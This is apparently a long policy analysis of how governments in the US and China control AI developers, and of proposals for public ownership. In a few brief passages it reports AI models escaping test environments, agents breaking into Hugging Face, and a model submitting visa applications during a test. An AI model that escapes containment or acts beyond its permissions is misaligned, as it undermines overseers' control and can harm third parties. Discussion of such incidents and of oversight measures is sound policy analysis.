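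A rough calculation shows why a company might volunteer. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day, so that a review delaying it by the full 30 days would cost $600 million. Suppose also that refusing might bring penalties that would cost it $4 billion, in line with the several billion dollars Anthropic feared losing to the Pentagon's penalties. The company would do better to accept the review if it saw more than a 15% chance of those penalties ($600 million divided by $4 billion). In practice the review would probably cost much less, because the company can do its own final testing during the same 30 days.

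This can work without anyone making a threat. Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly welcomed the order. Both may well have meant it, but a company in Anthropic's position would have had good reason to welcome the order either way.

Few smaller developers will build a model that crosses the threshold, so the order mostly doesn't apply to them. But many sell security software and would want early access to such models. If the government helps a large security company get a model a month before its smaller competitors, the large company can find and fix flaws in its customers' systems first and advertise that it did so. The smaller companies would have no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to.

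### The September accord

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's testing in May, did not sign.

"Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

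The accord calls for four layers of control at each company, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as in use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
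- **An outside auditor** assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from all of them.

These sensible measures cover more dangers than the June order does and, unlike the order, apply to models that a company is still training and may never sell. But the company designs the controls, employs the team and pays the auditor. The *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had staff who could see the problem, but they lacked the power to make anyone act on it. A board committee might have given them that power if its members had been willing to overrule the chief executive.

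Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but announced no way to enforce the accord, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). He argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. That argument is hard to reconcile with the accord's reliance on outside auditors, or with his own June order, which was based on the assumption that government experts could learn something useful about a model in 30 days.

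The accord's signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "only a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, is a major donor to Leading the Future, which wants a national standard that neither an accord nor an executive order can provide. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

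### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the government's dealings with AI companies. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its three vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

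The other two have closer ties to the companies' disputes. Emil Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the assessment that called the company a "hostile party". Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders are among that super PAC's biggest donors. These ties don't prove that either man will be unfair, but Michael is now building the system through which Anthropic and its competitors are to report breaches and other failures, and Anthropic has to trust him not to use its reports against it.

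The force's first action was to tell companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. It did so after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force's leaders warned that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated". The instruction may be a better reporting rule than California's SB 53 because it covers near misses that SB 53 leaves out. However, SB 53 sets deadlines and fines, while no statute lets the force penalise a company that does not report.

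At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gives it until 12 February 2027, or 120 days, to work out how the government should handle AI. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account obtained by Bloomberg (cited in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

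The September accord had no dates, but on 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX took part as xAI's owner.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to check on safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
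| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company with lax standards had met them all. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. By comparison, a financial auditor has a legal deadline and checks a listed company's accounts against rules the company did not write.

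Still, the promises may be more enforceable than they look. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving consumers, and has often done so when companies broke their own published privacy policies. A developer that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one would risk a similar suit. Under SB 53, California could also fine a large developer that put the accord's controls into its published safety framework and then ignored them. Ferguson may not want to sue companies that the president has praised, but California can enforce SB 53 without his approval.

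### Speed and secrets against public rules

An executive order can set up federal review quickly. Trump gave officials 60 days to design the early-access framework, whereas the EU's AI Act took years to reach enforcement. Speed matters because a new model can create a new danger within weeks, and few other government tools can respond that fast.

The government also knows things that no outside auditor does. The NSA knows of unpublished flaws in widely used software and knows how foreign spies attack American networks. It can keep those flaws secret while testing whether a model finds them. A public test would soon lose its value because developers could train their models to pass it, and hackers could learn from the questions.

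These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but not the threshold or the rules. Ball objected that most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance, so they may not know whether the government's review covers the model they are training. He thought the order was a mistake that lays the groundwork for a licensing system, and doubted that the intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer. He also suspected that officials wanted to hide that they had no better threshold than the 10^26 operations used in earlier rules.

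Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, welcomed the order and worried less about licensing. But he wanted CAISI, a civilian body that normally publishes its methods, to run the reviews, while the NSA offered a private test that developers could submit their models to. Hammond also warned that foreign customers might not trust an American model that had first passed through a spy agency. European governments would have reason to agree with him after the ICC's experience with Microsoft.

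The lack of an appeal matters as much as the secrecy. An American court can usually review an agency's final decision, but a request that a company accepts "voluntarily" is hard to challenge. Anthropic could sue over the supply-chain designation because Hegseth had issued a formal order under a statute, so judges could compare his reasons with the statute. If an official had only suggested that Anthropic wait another month before releasing a model, judges would have had no order to strike down. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives developers a right to reply and to appeal.

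This is also the part of the arrangement that a president could most easily abuse. Officials could approve a friendly company's model in three days and hold a critic's for three months, and both reviews would look like cooperation. Congress and the press would struggle to notice because they could not see the rules officials were supposed to follow. Nothing public suggests this has happened under the June order. But Judge Lin found that the same administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and some of the same officials now run the reviews.

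An arrangement built on presidential orders can also disappear quickly. Trump ended Biden's reporting rules in a day, and his successor could end early access just as easily or make its terms much harsher.

### What Congress could put in its place

A statute would have to settle who tests the models, whether anyone can block a release and when the duties begin. Two proposals differ widely on these questions.

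In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which already guards nuclear secrets. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

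Lori Trahan, the Democrat who helped draft the Great American AI Act, argues that the federal government cannot check every model itself. Under her own approach, the government would accredit private organisations, which would work inside AI companies and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short. Companies would also have to publish safety frameworks and could not silence whistleblowers.

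| | Executive Order 14409 | September accord | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Security and standards agencies | The company and an auditor it hires | Department of Energy | Private bodies the government accredits |
| What happens to a company that refuses | Nothing, officially | Nothing, officially | It may not release the model | Federal or state enforcement |
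| When duties begin | Never, since it creates none | Promises fall due from 31 December 2026 | Soon after the bill becomes law | Congress would decide |

Trahan's accredited auditors are the most attractive of these options. They could move faster than a government department, and although companies would pay them, as under the accord, they would also need the government's approval. Companies would still prefer lenient auditors, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw accreditation from any that missed obvious problems. The Energy Department would be better at testing for nuclear and other weapons risks, which requires secret knowledge.

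None of these approaches deals properly with AI that does AI research. The order's 30 days and the Senate bill's ban both depend on a model's release, but a company could use a powerful model internally for months to build its successor. The accord covers models in training but doesn't limit what a company may use them for. California's proposed cap on computing power for AI research done by AI goes much further than any of them.

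Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. But Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. The outgoing Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals from an earlier House task force and that consensus was "elusive".

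Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who led the 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws, said after the June order that it was Congress's turn to address catastrophic risk. The most likely bargain would give the industry a national standard that overrides some state laws in exchange for mandatory audits. Ball also supports preemption, because he thinks frontier models' national security risks are clearly a federal responsibility. Many Democrats have rejected that bargain before, and after winning the midterms they have less reason to accept it on weak terms.

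A narrow law that made the accord's audits compulsory has a fair chance of passing, particularly if its supporters attach it to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. The six companies would find it awkward to oppose something they have already promised to do, and the accord mentions that Congress might one day write its measures into law. Congress looks unlikely to create a power to block releases while Trump is president.

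## China: companies under party control

No election in China can remove the Communist Party, and Chinese courts answer to it. The state can therefore move against an AI company faster than any American or European regulator. But the largest AI developers are private businesses, and the government depends on them.

### Ant Group and Jack Ma

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. In autumn 2020 it was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest listing in history. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" and regulators of stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin.

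The regulators had good reason to worry about Ant. It arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of the lending on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses. Draft rules published on 2 November would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. On 100 billion yuan of such loans, Ant would have to put up at least 30 billion instead of about 2 billion. But the securities regulator had approved the listing less than two weeks earlier, when Ant's figures were already public, so the speech probably explains the timing.

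Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined the company 7.1 billion yuan that July. Caijing, a Chinese business magazine, reports that Ant's valuation fell from 2.1 trillion yuan before the planned listing to 567.1 billion in 2023. Ant never challenged the suspension of its listing in court, where it would have had little hope of winning.

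The government later let Ma return. He attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. DIGITIMES's *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence* (2026) describes a rare public appearance in which he planted rice with Alibaba and Ant executives. In August 2026 he bought more than $76 million of Alibaba shares to show confidence in its AI, according to a source in Yicai Global's *Jack Ma Invests USD76 Million to Raise Stake in Alibaba, Source Says*. Ant now also develops AI models. CKGSB Knowledge's *Ant Group's Quiet Return* describes its plans to list its international business in Hong Kong.

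### Party committees and 1% stakes

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires the company to support it. In state-owned firms, these organisations help make major decisions. In private firms they have less formal power, but founders know to take them seriously. In 2018, after regulators closed a joke app owned by ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, the company's founder publicly promised to strengthen its party work and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

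The state also buys "golden shares", very small stakes with special rights. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports that in 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. An ordinary investor with 1% can rarely appoint a director.

A state-linked fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and chose one of its three directors, Wu Shugang. He has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, and some control over content, according to Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*. State investors took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and the social network Weibo. Western proposals for state shareholding often aim to earn money for the public, but these stakes are too small to earn much.

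Sayari (2026), a company that sells data on corporate ownership, thinks Xi originally wanted the party and the technology industry to help each other, and probably did not set out to limit private companies. That may be right. The other two directors could also outvote Wu in theory, but they would be defying a government that can fine the company or close its apps.

### The registers of algorithms and models

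Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. They file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The regulator published its first list in August 2022, with 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

The rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are stricter. A company must assess the safety of any service it offers to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and file the service with the regulator. This is legally a filing rather than a licence application, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. American pre-release review is officially voluntary and deals mainly with hacking.

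The number of generative AI services filed with the regulator grew from 302 at the end of 2024 to 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, built on models that other companies had already filed, had completed a simpler local registration. The regulator accepted 133 services in September and October. Shanghai accounted for 211 by early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). Foreign companies must also file, and Apple has done so for its AI service.

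These figures suggest that filing is not a great obstacle for most companies, although the notice omits services the regulator refused or delayed. The rules also exempt models a company does not offer to the public in China, including those it uses only internally.

### What a chatbot must refuse

A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test a service before filing it. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The others include discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of privacy.

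| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a company from making its chatbot refuse every political question. The test questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and leading figures, and a model that refused 16 out of 300 would fail. The model has to give acceptable answers about politics, which is harder than refusing. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials also question models directly. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

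### Staff, takeovers and chips

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips. China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and managers of state firms, according to 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026).

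Chinese officials grew more worried about losing staff and technology after Meta bought Manus, a start-up whose AI agents browse the web and write reports. The start-up had offices in Beijing and Wuhan but became a Singapore company in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta completed the purchase, worth at least $2 billion, on 29 December.

About four months after Meta bought Manus, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reportedly told Meta to reverse the deal on security grounds (Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*). Manus had moved its headquarters abroad but was still within the Chinese government's reach. By August it was becoming independent again and deleting some users' data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

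The state also influences where companies get their compute. It has planned eight regional data-centre hubs, and local governments subsidise computing for start-ups. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Requiring Chinese chips helps the country's chipmakers and reduces the harm that American export controls can do, but it can also slow AI developers down. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, but the company went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures.

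### Where control runs out

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek privately, with money from his hedge fund, and its models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang led the company's fundraising and kept control of it. But powerful state-backed institutions joined a funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. More generally, Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes the state as a dominant source of money for technology start-ups. Investment on this scale gives officials influence over the companies they fund, but also a reason not to ruin them.

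Parts of the government also disagree with each other. The internet regulator's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Academics, companies and other officials objected. The seven agencies that jointly issued the final version required only effective measures to improve the data, and stated that the government should encourage innovation as well as safety.

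Provinces compete for the same industries. In July 2025, Xi complained that officials everywhere proposed the same projects (AI, computing power and electric vehicles) and asked whether every province needed them. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism", which describes this competition better than the idea of a single plan.

Published weights are harder for the state to control. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has climbed the global rankings of open models. The Chinese government could order companies to stop publishing weights, but it would lose the foreign users and prestige that open models have brought.

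The state has loosened and tightened its control over time. Regulators eased their campaign against technology companies at the end of 2022, when the economy was weak, but Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* describes the state buying special shares during the same period. The travel limits of 2026 show that the state can tighten control again while promoting the industry.

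### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence on whether AI helps the Chinese state suppress protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 9,267 events from 2014 to 2020 that news reports recorded as protests, demands or threats. They compared these with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified which contracts went to 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI.

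Police bought more of this AI after unrest in their prefecture, an area below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure varies), police purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

A fast-growing city might have more protests and more police contracts without one causing the other, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from protests elsewhere in China that day. This gave a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38. But the result depended on how the software randomly split the data. The median over 100 splits was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

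They then tested whether the purchases worked, by comparing how prefectures reacted to weather that usually makes protest more likely. Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the effect was smaller:

0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69

This is a reduction of about a quarter, though the data fit anything from almost no reduction to about half. Cameras and AI together reduced the effect by at least half. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that police use mattered rather than a local government's general liking for technology.

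Police departments also hired fewer people a year after buying the AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the most direct evidence for the argument that automation lets rulers depend on fewer people. Two years after a company got its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. A Chinese company that sells surveillance technology therefore has a financial reason to help the state, even if no official sits on its board.

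The study has important limits. Beraja and colleagues infer the police's motives from the timing of their purchases, and the contracts do not show how police used the software. The researchers also cannot distinguish protests that police prevented through arrests from those that never began because people were afraid. News reports miss some unrest, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive events. The data end before chatbots became common. The researchers say they do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

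### Protection from companies

Chinese rules give people some protection against businesses. The 2022 algorithm rules let users turn off personalised recommendations and forbid companies from using people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. They also require platforms that assign work, such as food delivery apps, to protect workers' pay, rest and working hours. In earlier guidance, regulators had told delivery companies not to base deadlines on the fastest times their algorithms could find.

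People can sometimes enforce such rights. A law professor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that wanted to scan visitors' faces, and by 2021 the courts had ordered it to delete his data. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a ruling that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker after giving his job to AI. In September 2026 the internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's summary of a Gizmodo report. The regulator may be acting as much from fear of data reaching an American company as from concern for users' privacy.

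The United States has no comparable national rules on delivery algorithms, so a Chinese courier may have better rights on paper than an American one. But he has little protection if the police put his face on a watch list. China's privacy law covers state bodies but lets them collect data without telling people if notice would obstruct official work. No Chinese court is publicly known to have stopped a police facial-recognition system, whereas the court in The Hague stopped SyRI.

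### Does government control protect the public?

China is a difficult case for the view that the main danger is companies escaping government control. The state halted Ant's listing ten days after Ma's speech, while Robodebt's victims waited five years for the Australian government to end the scheme. Chinese officials can also inspect, fund or break up an AI company without waiting for a legislature, but these powers don't give citizens a way to challenge the officials.

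When the party subdued the companies, it also removed a possible check on the state. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, criticise the government and win part of its case in court. A Chinese developer that refused to help the police could not expect an independent hearing, and its founder might not be allowed to leave the country. The check may have been limited, because the facial-recognition companies had little wish to refuse, and more independent companies might have sold the police the same systems.

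Supporters of government control can fairly answer that they want control by an elected government under the law, which China has never had. China's experience is still relevant to powers that a democratic executive can use in secret or without appeal, such as the power behind the American export order that shut down two models. An elected government could use those powers much as an unelected one could, at least until the next election. China's experience is not an argument against the EU's AI Act, because a court can cancel fines imposed under it.

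## Proposals for public ownership

In 2026 President Trump, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all suggested that the American public should own part of the AI industry. They disagreed about how much control should come with the shares. Control does not depend only on the size of a stake. The Chinese state influences some technology companies through 1% stakes, while an ordinary investor could own 5% of a company without having any influence over it.

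| Form of public ownership | Example | What the public would gain | What its representatives could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth fund or small stake | OpenAI's reported 5% offer | A share of any profits | Nothing |
| Votes and board seats | Sanders's fund | Profits, and influence over directors | Decisions that come before the board |
| State-run project | A government laboratory for the most advanced AI | Ownership of the models | Any step in the project, if the officials in charge agree |
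| Public model beside private ones | Switzerland's Apertus | A model that anyone can run | Nothing at private companies |

### A 5% stake

On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links the remark to growing hostility to AI among Trump's supporters.

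In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company. Under the plan, other leading AI companies would also put 5% of their shares into a single public fund, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, its contribution would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. Any yearly income from the shares would be far smaller.

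OpenAI modeled its proposal on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Politicians can cut such payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so.

As of December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have taken a stake in a frontier AI developer, and a deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress. But the administration had acquired stakes in more than 20 other companies, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026). The government paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

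AI companies have selfish reasons to offer shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a small stake could give the companies legitimacy and cost them less than a competition case would. He would allow one only if a separate fund held the shares, its votes were capped or suspended, and the companies got no bailouts and no protection from liability or competition law.

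### Half the shares

In an interview published in Newsday (2026), Sanders dismissed small stakes as a way to "buy off the public". His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of any company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies that also run other businesses would first have to separate their AI operations.

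A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could block decisions it thought would hurt Americans, such as those likely to cause mass unemployment.

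Sanders expects the fund to pay out 5% of its value a year, which is $350 billion on $7 trillion of stock, or more than $1,000 per person. The bill forbids the fund to sell shares, so he expects the money to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But the fund would own only half of each company, and the other shareholders would presumably receive the same dividends. The companies would therefore have to distribute $700 billion a year, and Sanders acknowledged that many of them make no profit.

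The threshold would also give companies just below it a strong reason to stop growing or to split in two. A company with $199 million in AI sales would have to give up half its stock if it sold a few million dollars more.

Half the votes would let the commission block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholders. But shareholders seldom vote on whether to release a model. Managers decide that, supervised by directors whom the shareholders elect. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board instead of ordinary shareholders. The law would have to override arrangements like this for the public's shares to give it an equal say in how the company is run.

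Huddleston and DeHaven also doubt that the plan is constitutional, because the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation. Congress has broad power to tax, but a tax that takes half of a company's stock would certainly be challenged in court.

### Thierer's reply

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects both plans. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity deals "soft" nationalisation. He argues that both would make officials choose which companies and technical approaches succeed, so companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. He would rather tax broadly and apply general laws to AI.

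Thierer's best evidence is U.S. Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, the Trump administration obtained a golden share and later used it to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer fears that officials with similar influence over an AI company would use it to change its models' answers. This is a serious danger because users would find a biased answer much harder to notice than a plant kept open. The golden share pays no dividend, so the government got control without income, which is the opposite of OpenAI's proposal.

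Thierer's history is less convincing. He credits America's success in computing to companies that experimented without asking permission, but those companies built on an internet that began as a government project. One of his main examples of capture is the board that once set American airlines' routes and fares, which regulated the airlines but didn't own them. That example is a better argument against writing special rules for one industry than against public shareholding.

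Another R Street Institute article looks at European companies with state shareholders. In 2015 the French government wanted the double votes that French law gives long-term shareholders, but Renault's board planned to keep one vote per share. The government raised its stake in the carmaker from 15% to almost 20%, which helped it defeat the board's plan. So a government can use a minority stake as a means of control if it is willing to change the size of the stake or the voting rules. But the article's claim that state ownership "reliably produces stagnation" does not fit its own example of Airbus, which became an equal of Boeing even though European governments interfered in its factories for decades.

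### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States has put a powerful new technology entirely in public hands once before, with atomic energy. In 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and the army ran the factories that made them. Scientists from the wartime project lobbied against a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which President Truman signed on 1 August.

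The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Information about making weapons or fuel was secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government, unless the commission released it.

Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. It had its own expert staff, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", so it knew far more about atomic weapons than any committee of Congress now knows about frontier AI.

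Despite this knowledge, the committee was not a reliable check. Its members came to see themselves as champions of atomic energy. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed with them. McMahon, who then chaired the joint committee, pressed Truman to go ahead, and Truman did.

Secrecy also hid harm to citizens. Doctors working for the wartime bomb project and the commission that succeeded it injected hospital patients with plutonium, in most cases without their informed consent. In 1947 a commission official told staff to withhold documents about experiments on people if releasing them might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The full story emerged only in the 1990s. The commission also told people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were safe. Congress apologised to them and offered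 compensation in 1990, almost four decades after the tests began.

### What changed in 1954

The US government's monopoly on atomic bombs ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one that spies had helped it build. Its monopoly on civilian reactors lasted until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build and run them under licence. The government owned the fuel for another ten years.

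The 1954 Act gave the commission two conflicting jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1956 it approved an experimental reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts, and withheld their report. This time the joint committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, protested, and in 1957 Congress made the advisers' reports public and required hearings on new reactors. The Detroit reactor partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

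Oversight worked in 1957 because the committee learned of a specific disagreement among experts and could change the law, but it worked badly when the committee shared the commission's ambitions and the people at risk knew nothing. In 1974, twenty years after combining the two jobs, Congress abolished the commission and gave safety to a separate regulator.

Critics of nationalising AI draw a different lesson. According to OODA Loop's summary, The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* blames the commission for favouring weapons over electricity and argues that electricity could have become almost free. The criticism about weapons is fair, at least until 1954, but the claim about electricity is not, because most of the cost of nuclear power lies in building the plants, and private companies never made that cheap.

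### How AI differs from atomic energy

By 1946 the US government had paid for the atomic bomb and owned the factories that made it, so public ownership required taking little from private owners. Private investors have paid for most frontier AI, and buying out OpenAI and Anthropic at their valuations would cost well over a trillion dollars.

Hardly any civilians used atomic energy in 1946, whereas more than a billion people now use AI. A state monopoly would have to serve hospitals, software companies and schools, or leave them with older models. The secrecy rules of 1946 would be very hard to apply to a technology that companies sell to the public and researchers discuss openly.

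A government that wanted a monopoly on frontier AI would have to control the chips that train models, and it could do that without owning any AI companies. Model weights are harder to control, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The chips are more like uranium, which is scarce and which inspectors can weigh.

### One central project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at practically all mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether this is wise, but notes that the president might be able to start such a programme under the Defense Production Act. The government could claim most of the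 available computing power for national defence, which could prevent large training runs elsewhere without formally nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

The main arguments for a single project are security and caution. Companies may be unable to protect their model weights from foreign spies without government help. Competition also gives companies a reason to rush, and Anthropic cited it when it weakened its promise to pause. A single project would have no domestic rivals, so its leaders could spend six months on safety tests without losing customers.

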